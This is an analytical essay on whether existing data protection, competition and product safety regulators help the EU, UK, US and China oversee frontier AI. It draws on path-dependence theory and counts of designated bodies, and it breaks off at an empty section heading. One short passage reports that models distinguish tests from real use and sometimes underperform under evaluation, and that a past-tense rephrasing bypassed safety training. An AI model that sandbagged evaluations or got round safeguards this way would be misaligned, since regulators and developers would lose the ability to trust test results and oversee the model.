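# Do existing regulators determine how well a jurisdiction can govern frontier AI? Evidence from the EU, the UK, the US and China

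## What overseeing frontier AI requires, and what regulators already had

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The models write software, answer expert-level questions and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. Governments have tried to oversee them since about 2023. Most of the bodies they turned to already had another job, such as protecting personal data, policing monopolies, checking product safety or, in China, controlling what people publish online.

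The transfer hypothesis is that a jurisdiction with strong regulators in those older fields will also oversee frontier AI well. The form hypothesis is the more modest claim that older regulators shape what AI rules look like and who enforces them, whether or not oversight improves. The misfit hypothesis is that older regulators do some harm by steering governments towards tools that do not suit frontier models. The power hypothesis is that old institutions play a small part, and that oversight depends mainly on where the developers are based and what governments want. The EU, the UK, the US and China are useful for comparing these hypotheses because the EU and the UK shared most of the relevant law until 2020, while the US and China are home to nearly all the leading developers.

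### Where the frontier begins

The frontier moves with the technology, which makes it hard to define in a statute. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed an early definition for policymakers: highly capable foundation models (broadly trained models that others can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition covers models that only could be dangerous because they wanted duties to begin before anyone knew whether a particular model was. They conceded that it was too loose for a legal text. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold, and extends it to agents and robots that run on such models.

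Legislators have preferred to define frontier models by a numerical threshold. The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" and attaches extra duties to models with "systemic risk", a class that starts from a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations used in training. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros and counted only a handful of companies that made these models. California's threshold is ten times higher. Senate Bill 53, which the policy archive AGORA lists as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The same model can therefore meet the EU's threshold but not California's. A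 numerical threshold does at least let developers work out before training whether the law will apply.

### Why these models are hard to regulate

Few companies can afford to develop leading AI models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one at hundreds of millions of dollars and finds that it has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. A small number of firms is easier to supervise, but almost nobody outside them can afford to repeat a training run to check a developer's account of it, so authorities depend on the companies they supervise for most of their evidence. By the same report's count, the US produced nearly two-thirds of notable models in 2024 and China about a quarter, so European and British authorities have the added difficulty of mostly supervising companies with headquarters abroad, although Mistral is based in France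 and Google DeepMind in London.

Much of what a model can do takes shape during training, before any customer sees it, and developers cannot reliably predict the result. But Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent gains to techniques that developers apply after the initial run, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. This makes thresholds that count only training compute less effective. A single inspection at release is also not enough, since a model that passed can become more capable later. Inspections are also unreliable, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and in some experiments have underperformed under evaluation. Researchers have also bypassed safety training by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

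The same model can power a hospital's records tool, a bank's customer service and a student's homework helper, so all three share any fault in it. A health regulator oversees the hospital and a financial regulator oversees the bank, but it may be nobody's job to examine the model they share. Responsibility is also divided, because the developer, the company that builds the application, the organisation that deploys it and the user each control part of what happens.

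Some of the risk arises before a product is released. Leading companies run internal systems more capable than anything they sell, and such a system could be stolen or escape its developer's control during internal use. The AI Act does little to address these risks. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act covers only models on the EU market and excludes those still in research, development or prototyping. California, by contrast, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Publishing a model's weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour, creates a further problem because anyone can then copy and modify the model, and the copies cannot be recalled.

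### What a regulator needs

Regulatory capacity is whatever an authority needs to act. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) divides it into expertise, coherence among the institutions involved, and the authority to sanction. A fuller list is more useful for frontier AI: legal powers, access to information, expertise, money and staff, credible sanctions, and coordination with other bodies.

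Legal powers have to reach the model and its developer as well as the finished product. Senate Bill 53 does this by requiring large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The same statute can also give regulators access to information. Under the bill, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

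Regulators need enough expertise to judge the evidence they receive. If a developer's tests suggest that a new model gives little help to someone making a biological weapon, someone at the regulator has to be able to tell whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out that ability. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses the sociologists Collins and Evans's distinction between the expertise needed to talk credibly with practitioners and the expertise needed to do the work. AI regulators rely on the first kind, which becomes less useful as systems become harder to inspect. Weak expertise also produces bad rules. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which Siegmann and Anderljung thought close to technically impossible on an ordinary reading.

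Money and staff limit how much of this an authority can do at once. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), it competes with member states' authorities for scarce specialists, and only two of its six units enforce the rules on AI agents.

A sanction is credible when the developer expects the authority to use it. An order to withdraw a model from sale is a severe penalty, but the threat of one is not credible if the authority lacks the staff to build a case. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a study of misinformation law around the world, concluded that formal powers do not by themselves indicate enforcement capacity. It gives the suggestive example of South Korea, where apprehensions rose in 2024 at the same time as the police set up a dedicated task force.

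Regulators need to coordinate because one model can break several laws at once. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) discusses sandboxes, schemes in which a company tests a system under a regulator's supervision. A company in a sandbox still answers to the authorities for data protection, equality, consumer protection and competition, so whoever runs the sandbox needs to know when a test raises an issue that another regulator handles.

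An authority that is strong in one of these respects cannot always make up for weakness in another. The UK's AI Security Institute has technical staff who test frontier models, but it has no power to impose sanctions. A data protection authority can impose heavy fines but may have no staff who have trained a large model.

### The three inherited regimes

Data protection law gives people rights over information about themselves and requires any organisation that uses such information to have a legal ground for doing so. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, people can demand a copy of their data, have mistakes corrected and in some cases have the data deleted. An organisation planning risky processing must assess the risk first, and must consult the data protection authority if it cannot reduce that risk. Most enforcement, though, comes later,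 when a complaint, a leak or a news story prompts an investigation. The authority can then require documents, order the processing to stop and impose a fine. It can act on a frontier model when the training set or the model's answers contain personal data. If a model helped someone make a weapon without using personal data, the authority would have very little basis for acting.

Competition law is about market power. Its conduct rules prohibit cartels and the abuse of a dominant position, and the authority normally has to investigate and prove a breach after the firm has acted. Siegmann and Anderljung contrast this with the EU's Digital Markets Act, which tells the largest platforms in advance what they may not do. Merger control also works in advance. Firms notify the authority of large deals, and it can block them or attach conditions. In AI, competition law gives authorities a say over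 chip supply, cloud contracts and the investments that tie a developer to a larger company. Authorities also have strong powers to demand internal documents, but they have no legal standard for whether a model is safe.

Product safety law does have such a standard, and it applies both before and after sale. Before sale, a manufacturer checks its goods against legal requirements, usually using technical standards, and an independent body also checks riskier goods. In the EU, the manufacturer declares that a product complies by putting the CE mark on it. After sale, market surveillance authorities inspect goods and can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall them. The EU built the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems on this pattern, a case of path dependence, in which an early institutional choice makes later choices in the same direction easier. The pattern suits products with a known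 purpose and stable properties, such as kettles, but general-purpose models have neither.

The table lists the main body for each regime. In the EU, national authorities handle most data protection and product safety oversight. The US has no general data protection statute, so the Federal Trade Commission relies on its power over unfair and deceptive business practices.

| Regime | Jurisdiction | Main body | Founding year | Strongest sanction |
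|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | EU | National data protection authorities, with the European Data Protection Board coordinating | 2018 for the Board; 1970s for the oldest national authorities | Ban on processing; fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Data protection | UK | Information Commissioner's Office | 1984, as the Data Protection Registrar | Ban on processing; fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
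| Data protection | US | Federal Trade Commission | 1914 | Binding orders, which can require deletion of data and of models built on it |
| Data protection | China | Cyberspace Administration of China | 2011 | Suspension of business or loss of licence; fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover |
| Competition | EU | European Commission | 1958 | Merger ban or break-up; fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
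| Competition | UK | Competition and Markets Authority | 2014 | Merger ban or break-up; fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Competition | US | Federal Trade Commission, alongside the Justice Department's Antitrust Division | 1914 for the Commission | Court-ordered break-up; prison for cartel members |
| Competition | China | State Administration for Market Regulation | 2018 | Order to undo a merger; fine of up to 10% of annual sales, with multiples for especially serious cases |
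| Product safety | EU | National market surveillance authorities | Varies by country | Withdrawal or recall |
| Product safety | UK | Office for Product Safety and Standards | 2018 | Recall; criminal prosecution |
| Product safety | US | Consumer Product Safety Commission, with separate agencies for cars and medical devices | 1972 | Mandatory recall; civil penalties |
| Product safety | China | State Administration for Market Regulation | 2018 | Recall; loss of business licence |

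China's market regulator and the UK's competition authority have more experience than their founding years suggest, because both took over the work of older agencies.

### Four tests of oversight

To check whether any of these bodies oversees frontier AI effectively, one can ask whether it obtained information from the developer, how quickly it did so, whether any of its binding measures survived appeal, and whether the developer changed what it did.

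Information here means something the authority did not already have, such as internal test results, training records or access to an unreleased model. Speed is the time from the first request to a usable answer, which matters because the best models improve noticeably from month to month. The question about appeals is whether a court later strikes down the order. A change in conduct might be an extra safeguard, a delayed release or the withdrawal of a feature. It is the hardest of the four to establish, since companies alter their products for many reasons. The best evidence is usually the timing of the change and the company's stated reason for it.

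The tests have blind spots. A developer that complies quietly because it fears enforcement leaves no case to count. Visible enforcement also tends to cluster in places with better administration and reporting, as *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* warns of its own data. This is a particular problem for China, where enforcement information is not equally public across sectors, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) observes. Surviving an appeal also means little where companies seldom take a regulator to court. The subject of each case matters as well as its result, because an authority could pass all four tests in a case about the wording of a privacy notice and learn nothing about whether a model is dangerous.

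Using existing indexes would be less work, but they mostly measure something else. Prabhakar and colleagues score what a jurisdiction's policies provide on paper and state that they do not estimate enforcement success. Comparisons of legal texts have the same limit. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) criticises earlier studies for seldom looking at how rules worked in practice, but it also concentrates on formal instruments. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, covers 195 governments and takes account of a country's technology sector, so a country can score well because AI companies are based there. Testing the power hypothesis requires keeping the presence of those companies separate from the quality of the country's regulators.

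The World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries is more careful than most, since it separates adopting a rule from implementing it and gives no overall ranking. But it is a poor test of the transfer hypothesis. It leaves out general data protection rules, and it covers the EU only through France, Germany and Italy. It records enforcement as a yes or no, without showing how long a case took or whether the developer changed anything. About two-thirds of the countries have relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, but only around a quarter have them for reporting incidents, so a country could have many institutions while information still fails to reach the authorities. High-income countries do better overall and tend to have older, better-funded regulators, so a correlation between old institutions and AI readiness might only reflect wealth.

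Perception indexes have a worse problem, because reputations formed in older fields influence the ratings. The World Bank's indicator of regulatory quality, for example, combines the opinions of businesses, households and experts on whether a government makes sound rules that help the private sector develop. It has nothing to do with AI models. If researchers asked the same people to rate AI oversight, an admirer of the GDPR might well give the EU high marks just because of the GDPR, and the transfer hypothesis would look true whatever the regulators had done.

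## How path dependence works and what it predicts

The EU's use of product safety law for high-risk AI is an example of path dependence, a term with a loose sense and a strict one. In the loose sense, earlier events affect later ones, which is true of nearly everything and so predicts very little. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argued for the strict sense, in which each step in one direction makes another step the same way more likely, because changing course keeps getting harder. He took this sense from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who compared the process to climbing a tree. The climber can move from one branch to another but usually stays on the one where she started.

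### Increasing returns

Economists say such a process has increasing returns. Pierson illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of drawing red rises from a half to two-thirds. Later draws change the odds much less. If the urn holds 1,000 balls, 600 of them red, one more red ball raises the red share only from 60% to 60.04%. The mix therefore settles down, but nobody can predict the final mix at the start, and a hundred repetitions would probably give a hundred different mixes.

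The economist W. Brian Arthur, on whose work Pierson relies, listed four properties of these processes: nobody can tell at the start which outcome will win, changing course gets harder over time, early accidents do not cancel out, and the winner may be worse than an option that was passed over. The last property is awkward for the transfer hypothesis, because path dependence can explain why a government gives AI to an existing regulator, but the process would work the same way whether or not that regulator was good at the job.

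The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1985. Typists trained on the layout that offices had, and offices bought the layout that typists knew, so rival layouts had little chance. Arthur traced this kind of lock-in to four conditions: high set-up costs, learning, benefits from doing what others do, and people's tendency to choose the option they expect to win. The economist Douglass North argued that all four apply to institutions.

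Setting up a data protection authority, for example, takes a statute, a budget and years of recruitment, and a government gets more from that investment by giving the authority extra work. The staff get better at running investigations. Companies hire privacy officers and lawyers who know the authority's procedures, so they find a new rule easier to follow if it uses the same ones. If they expect the authority to get the AI job, they start preparing for that, which makes the appointment easier still. North thought the effect was strongest across a whole network of organisations that develop around one another. A government can close an agency fairly quickly, but the courts, law firms and professional qualifications that have adapted to it will remain.

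The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that harmful lock-in is common. They argued that investors can profit by backing a better option even if it loses money at first, so markets will usually adopt it. Pierson thought this argument had considerable merit for some markets but little relevance to institutions. No investor can buy a badly designed regulator and fix it, and no rival regulator will take its customers. A public body's performance is also hard to judge, especially in frontier AI. If an authority reports no dangerous capability in a new model, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the model has none or the authority missed it.

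Elected politicians also make change harder, because they suffer the political damage from a reform while in office and the benefits usually arrive under somebody else. In 1981, when an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, Stockman did not want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem". The people who design institutions also put obstacles in the way of change, partly to stop opponents undoing their work. Pierson accepted that governments can sometimes make everyone switch at once, as Britain did with the metric system, but in that case switching was fairly easy and the main difficulty was getting people to do it together.

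### Why a short horizon favours the old agency

In an invented example, a government wants an agency to supervise frontier models. Extending an existing agency costs 5, plus 3 a year to run it, because its staff are not specialists and have to buy in help. A new agency costs 20 to set up and 1 a year to run. The total costs are equal after 7.5 years. A government that looks four years ahead sees a total of 17 for the existing agency and 24 for a new one, so it extends the existing agency. Over ten years the new agency would be cheaper, at 30 compared with 35.

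Suppose the government extends the old agency and the next government reconsiders. The 5 has already been spent, so the choice is now between 3 a year for the old agency and 20 plus 1 a year for a new one, which would take ten years to pay for itself. If the old agency has meanwhile learned to do the work for 2.5 a year, the payback time rises to just over 13 years. The cost of leaving the path has gone up, although each government chose the cheaper option over its own horizon.

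These figures count only spending. If the old agency is also worse at the job, and the resulting harm is valued at another 1 a year, the new agency becomes the better choice after five years. A government with a four-year horizon will still extend the old one, so a poor fit can persist even when everybody knows about it.

The example assumes that extension is cheap to set up, which it may not be. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, pointed out that changing the structure of an existing institution takes time, effort and political goodwill, so building a new one might be quicker and cheaper. If extension cost 15 to set up in the example, the new agency would be cheaper after only 2.5 years, and even a short-sighted government would prefer it. Stix also noted that governments often respond to unexpected events with existing bodies and laws, because those are available immediately.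 Which consideration matters more presumably depends on how much the old agency would have to change.

### Sequences and critical junctures

The sociologist James Mahoney distinguished self-reinforcing sequences from reactive ones in a 2000 article, and *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) reproduces his definitions. In a self-reinforcing sequence, an institutional pattern forms and then reproduces itself over a long period, through increasing returns or a similar mechanism. In a reactive sequence, each event causes the next, and the chain can end far from where it started. California's Senate Bill 53 came out of a reactive sequence. The legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Several AI companies objected, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice, and legislators drew on the experts' report when they wrote the narrower SB 53.

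Mahoney calls a sequence path-dependent only if early events have an outsized effect, the first of them is contingent, meaning that earlier conditions cannot explain it, and the sequence then has a kind of inertia. The contingency condition is demanding. The EU's treaties give it strong powers over the internal market and weaker ones in many other areas. If that meant the EU was always going to regulate AI through product law, earlier conditions would explain the choice, and it would not be path-dependent in Mahoney's sense. It could still be path-dependent in Pierson's narrower sense, which requires only that moving along a path makes it harder to leave.

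Many accounts place the contingent choice in a critical juncture, a term that Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) complained scholars used casually. *The Study of Critical Junctures* defines it as a relatively short period in which the usual economic, cultural, ideological and organisational constraints loosen. Powerful people then have more plausible options than usual, and their decisions may have much larger consequences. To show that a period was a critical juncture, a researcher has to follow the decisions closely and ask what would have happened if the people involved had chosen another available option.

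OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations over the AI Act, seems to have only partly loosened the constraints of earlier choices. The final law contains rules for general-purpose models that the Commission had not proposed. But member states had been discussing duties for general-purpose systems before the release, so some version of the rules might have passed anyway. ChatGPT probably did more to strengthen them than to put them on the agenda. The negotiators also kept the product safety design.

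### Gradual change

Institutions also change gradually. In their *Introduction* to a 2005 volume on advanced economies, Streeck and Thelen argued that scholars of national models tended to understate change, or to treat every change as a minor adjustment that kept the old system going. They and others named several forms of gradual change, of which layering, conversion and drift are the most useful here.

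In layering, legislators add new rules and leave the old ones in place. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act mainly covered systems with a particular use. The product safety part of the law was poorly suited to general-purpose models. During the negotiations, legislators added a chapter on those models and kept the rest.

In conversion, officials use unchanged rules for a new purpose. The US Federal Trade Commission has had power over deceptive business practices since 1938. In 2021 it used that power to make the company behind the photo app Ever delete facial recognition models developed with users' pictures.

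Drift happens when rules stay the same but their effect changes because the world around them does. The AI Act's compute threshold could drift as developers get more of their capability gains after the initial training run. The Commission can amend the threshold, so it would be partly responsible for any drift.

Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen later argued, in a 2010 book chapter, that the form of change depends on whether opponents can block it and on how much discretion the rules leave to those who apply them. Where opponents can block reform, they expected layering if the rules are strict and drift if the rules are loose. Where opponents cannot, they expected loose rules to be converted and strict ones to be candidates for outright replacement. President Trump's revocation of Joe Biden's executive order on AI is a fairly clear case of replacement. The order had required developers of the largest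 models to report safety test results to the federal government, and Trump was able to revoke it without Congress on his first day back in office in January 2025.

An agency's name and founding year can therefore be misleading about how much has changed. Counting the countries that reused an existing body for AI will overstate continuity if the body now does quite different work, and understate it if a new body has taken over an old one's staff and methods.

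### Regulatory capacity and influence abroad

None of this explains why strong domestic regulators should have influence over companies based elsewhere, as the EU and, for the most part, the UK need. The traditional explanation is that foreign companies follow a large market's rules because they want to keep selling there. In *Even Giants Need a Club*, Bach and Newman (2005) did not dispute that market power is important, but they thought scholars had neglected domestic regulatory capacity. A government with a large market can threaten to withhold access, but the threat is credible only if its institutions can write and apply rules.

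Bach and Newman (2007) developed the argument for Europe. They thought market size could not satisfactorily explain Europe's growing influence over global rules, and they tested the argument on data privacy and financial market regulation, two fields in which the EU and the US were in dispute. The privacy dispute shows how the mechanism can work. The EU's 1995 data protection directive restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, and Europe had specialised national authorities to apply it. The US had a market of comparable size but no equivalent authority. In 2000 the two sides agreed on Safe Harbor, an arrangement that let American companies keep receiving European data if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles.

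This is useful but limited support for the transfer hypothesis. Bach and Newman called their two cases a first test. They explain influence over other jurisdictions' rules, and a country can have a lot of that influence while companies change very little. The Court of Justice of the EU struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 because it did not guarantee adequate protection, fifteen years after American companies had begun to rely on it. The argument also depends on companies wanting access to the market, and AI developers have sometimes been willing to wait or stay away. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment.

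### Four hypotheses and what would count against them

The transfer hypothesis assumes that what regulators learned in older fields is useful for frontier AI, which does not follow from the theory of increasing returns. Some of that knowledge is plausibly useful, because an agency that can already demand documents, run an investigation and defend a fine in court does not have to learn these things again. If the assumption is right, authorities with stronger records should get information sooner, lose fewer appeals and change more of what developers do. The hypothesis would be less credible if these authorities did no better on the four tests than weak or new ones, or did better only in cases about the subjects they already regulated.

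The form hypothesis assumes much less. It follows from set-up costs and the difficulty of changing the law, since officials find it easier to draft with familiar concepts and use enforcers they already pay for. Mei and Sag (2025) defend a broad version of it in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*. They argue that the EU's AI rules grew out of Europe's particular history and are mainly tools for managing risk and keeping a politically fragmented union stable, whereas many scholars attribute the rules to a commitment to fundamental rights. Mei and Sag support their view by comparing the EU with the US in data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, labour and misinformation. But their history starts with the rise of sovereign states in the seventeenth century, and a history that long could account for almost any rule the EU might have adopted.

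A more precise version would link particular features of an AI law to particular older laws. The form hypothesis would be weakened if jurisdictions with very different older regimes adopted much the same rules and kinds of enforcer, or if governments regularly passed over strong existing agencies. Reusing existing agencies is by itself weak evidence for the hypothesis, because almost any government would consider them first.

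The misfit hypothesis combines Arthur's point that a process can lock in an inferior option with Pierson's that politics is slow to correct mistakes. It predicts that older regulators will spend their time on personal data, market shares and product paperwork, while nobody examines whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The hypothesis would be much weaker if an older regulator used its existing powers to obtain good evidence about dangerous capabilities, or if legislators noticed the gap and closed it within a few years. The EU added rules for general-purpose models before the AI Act passed, which is some evidence that legislators can close the gap quickly. An agency can fit both the transfer and the misfit hypotheses if it gets prompt and complete answers to questions that have little to do with frontier risk.

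The power hypothesis comes from outside the theory, and is close to the market-power account that Bach and Newman thought incomplete. A government can use the courts and the police against a company whose headquarters, staff and data centres are on its territory. If the company has none of these there, the government mostly has to threaten its access to the market. The hypothesis would lose support if a foreign authority obtained information or changes that the developer's home government opposed, or if a home government that clearly wanted oversight, and had the developers on its territory, learned little from them.

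Some of the four jurisdictions test these hypotheses better than others. For the EU, the transfer hypothesis predicts good results and the power hypothesis predicts modest ones, so either outcome would help distinguish them. The UK offers a similar test, although Google DeepMind's presence in London complicates it. The US has frontier AI developers but no general data protection statute, so its results also help distinguish the hypotheses, at least for data protection. China has both the developers and a long-established apparatus for controlling online content, so success there would fit either hypothesis.

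### Tracing the EU's AI reform

Ronit Justo-Hanani (2022), in *The Politics of Artificial Intelligence Regulation and Governance Reform in the European Union*, tested several explanations against one another in a single case, the EU's AI policy from 2017 to the Commission's proposal for the AI Act in 2021. She mainly used process tracing, which means working through the record of a decision step by step and checking for the evidence that each explanation predicts. She also compared each explanation's predictions with the main features of the result.

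Her three explanations were global economic competition, the institutional structure of the EU, and the policy preferences of governments, companies and other groups inside the EU. The first is close to the power hypothesis, since it ties the reform to Europe's position relative to competing economies, and the second is close to the form hypothesis. She found that all three shaped the reform, which proceeded by increments, and that they help to explain different stages, from defining the problem to making the decision. The EU's institutional structure was necessary for the reform but not sufficient, because the same structure could have produced something else if competition and domestic preferences had been different.

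Mei and Sag list her paper among those that describe EU policy as rights-driven, but the two accounts are fairly compatible on institutions. Hers is more useful here because it tests rival explanations. A claim of necessity is still difficult to establish from one case, because it depends on a judgement about what an EU with different institutions would have done. The study also ends in 2021, before legislators added the rules on general-purpose models and before the Act became law in 2024. It explains why the EU chose its approach but doesn't assess whether the approach works, so it supports the form hypothesis and leaves the transfer hypothesis untested.

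### The objection that path dependence explains everything

The main objection to path dependence is that researchers can fit it to any outcome after the fact. If a government extends an old agency, they can call it lock-in; if it creates a new one, a critical juncture; and if it does a bit of both, layering. Each form of gradual change added to the theory makes it more realistic but harder to refute. Some researchers who use the theory share this concern. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* starts from the lack of a theory of causality in this literature, which makes it hard to know exactly what researchers mean when they call an event a critical juncture.

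Pierson replies by narrowing the claim. A researcher who says that a choice is path-dependent must name the mechanism and show that leaving became harder. Showing that the institution is old or serves a purpose today is not enough, since people may have set it up by accident or for reasons that no longer apply. Capoccia and Kelemen add that the researcher must identify the alternatives that were open at the time. If nobody seriously considered another option, or if switching was easy all along, path dependence is the wrong explanation.

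The EU's choice of enforcers meets the second condition fairly well, because a real alternative had been proposed beforehand. Stix records that the European Parliament called for a European AI agency in 2017 and again in 2019. The Commission's 2021 proposal instead gave much of the work to market surveillance authorities. It is harder to establish whether the cost of choosing an agency had risen. Member states may have preferred to keep enforcement in their own hands, which would make power a better explanation than sunk investment. The prior existence of the authorities cannot settle this, but correspondence and cost estimates from the time could help.

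The power hypothesis needs the same discipline, because anyone can say after the event that a government that failed to oversee its developers did not really want to. Evidence of what the government wanted therefore has to predate the case and come from something other than its outcome. Examples are the budget the government gave the authority and the laws it asked the legislature to pass.

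## Which bodies were given the job: counts across countries

The form hypothesis predicts that governments will mostly give the job of governing AI to existing bodies, and the simplest check is to count how often they have done so. Two sets of counts exist, one from a mapping of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and the other from several surveys of the EU's 27 member states, which had to name authorities under the AI Act by 2 August 2025. Neither set covers the US or China, and neither measures how well the bodies have done their jobs.

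### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) maps the rules on general-purpose AI in nineteen countries and the EU as of 30 July 2026. The countries include France, Japan, the UK, Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. A jurisdiction was eligible if no company headquartered there had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53. This criterion excluded the US and China. The UK was eligible even though Google DeepMind is in London, presumably because its parent company is American. The team chose the countries partly for regional spread and partly for the languages its members could read, and warned against generalising from them.

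The researchers searched statute books, ministry websites and regulators' guidance for documents that either define general-purpose AI or respond to risks specific to it, such as help with building biological weapons. They left out defence, court rulings and companies' voluntary commitments. They found 101 documents and split them into provisions. A language model did much of the first pass, and a researcher checked each provision against the original text. The researchers also recorded every public body that a document named, whether its government had created it for AI, and whether it had enforcement powers.

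The documents name 144 bodies. Governments created 31 of them for AI, 84 are older bodies that later received a formal AI mandate, and 29 are older bodies whose work covers AI without one. This means 113 bodies, or 78%, were created for some other purpose. By type, the 144 bodies include 53 ministries or departments, 33 sectoral regulators such as financial supervisors, 21 advisory bodies, 15 data protection authorities and only nine dedicated AI regulators.

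This fits the form hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. More than a third of the bodies are ministries, and almost any government that publishes an AI strategy will name its digital ministry in it. The study also has no comparable count for an earlier technology, so it is hard to tell whether 78% is high. Schwab and colleagues treat the count as a finding, but they offer the idea that reliance on old institutions explains why AI rules look the way they do only as a hypothesis for later research.

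About 48% of the 144 bodies, or roughly 69, have enforcement powers. Only four of these are among the 31 bodies that governments created for AI: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill. That leaves about 65 of the 113 older bodies with such powers, or 58%, compared with 13% of the new ones. Even among the nine dedicated AI regulators, five have none: the UK's AI Security Institute and its counterparts in Canada, Germany, India and Australia.

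Older regulators are more often able to impose penalties, but this gives the transfer hypothesis only limited support because the coding covers the powers a body has in general, whether or not it uses them over AI. A financial supervisor that can revoke a bank's licence counts as having enforcement powers, although OpenAI holds no licence that it could revoke. The coding also misses informal pressure. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert told the research team that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

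### How far the older bodies reach

A quarter of the 101 documents cover a single sector, and these contain 97 of the 382 provisions in the dataset. Financial supervisors seem to have the most leverage. Five financial documents contain 15 of the 55 recommendations that come from a body with the power to enforce them. Schwab and colleagues attribute this to supervisors' existing relationship with banks, because a bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions about it at their next meeting.

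That relationship covers the bank but usually not the company that trained the model. Of the 97 sectoral provisions, 25 apply to AI providers. Only four of those 25 concern evaluating the model itself (three in Singapore and one in the UK), and none is enforceable.

Rules on reporting serious incidents have a similar weakness. Eight of the dataset's 27 provisions on reporting use a channel that a government had set up for something else, such as cyberattacks or money laundering. South Korea's general AI law creates no reporting channel, and the country's only provision on reporting is in voluntary guidelines that ask financial companies to tell the financial supervisor. Existing channels also tend to keep their original reporting criteria, so there may be no duty to report a model failure that doesn't cause a data breach, an outage or a suspicious transaction, however serious the failure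 is.

This is the best support for the misfit hypothesis in the counts, although it concerns only the rules as written. Regulators can also correct a poor fit. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority kept its reporting channel but told the firms that use it to file a report whenever a suspicion involves generative AI or deepfakes. India added AI-assisted hacking to the events that companies must report within six hours.

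### Who got the job in the EU

The EU's member states make a better sample than the twenty jurisdictions, because all 27 had to implement the same law by the same date. Each needs at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves the independent organisations that check riskier products before sale. Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, that only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier models. National authorities oversee AI systems, such as recruitment software that may run on one of those models. Amendments passed in 2026 moved slightly more responsibility to the EU level, and some providers now report serious incidents directly to the AI Office. The member states' choices are therefore good evidence of how governments assign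 AI work, but only indirect evidence about frontier oversight.

*Emerging models of national competent authorities under the EU AI Act* (Parisini and Dervishaj, 2025) covers the eight states that had taken formal steps or announced a plan by April 2025. Six planned to use existing bodies, while Hungary and Poland planned new ones. The Act's deadline may explain part of this, since an existing regulator can start work sooner. Parisini and Dervishaj also raised the possibility that path dependency would hold back new approaches, but they could not check this because they had only formal documents.

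Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, repeated the exercise with information up to 23 July 2025 and found 14 published designs, two of which, for Bulgaria and Germany, were unofficial. Most states relied on existing bodies. Five gave some role to a new body or one taking on its first responsibilities, but only Spain and Poland had created authorities dedicated to AI. Luxembourg's, for example, was a medicines agency. The number of market surveillance authorities ranged from one, in four of the states, to 13 in another.

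Only nine of the 14 designs gave data protection authorities a role, although the European Data Protection Board had recommended in 2024 that states use them to supervise high-risk AI. The Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland left them out. Germany instead chose the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks. The reason given in a German draft law was that data protection authorities focus mainly on fundamental rights, which could hinder innovation. The authorities called the plan a "massive weakening of fundamental rights".

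This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the form hypothesis. Experience in a closely related field did not guarantee an authority the job, and in Germany it seems to have been a disadvantage. The weaker claim, that governments reuse some existing body, fits almost every state but does not predict which body they choose.

### From the 2025 deadline to late 2026

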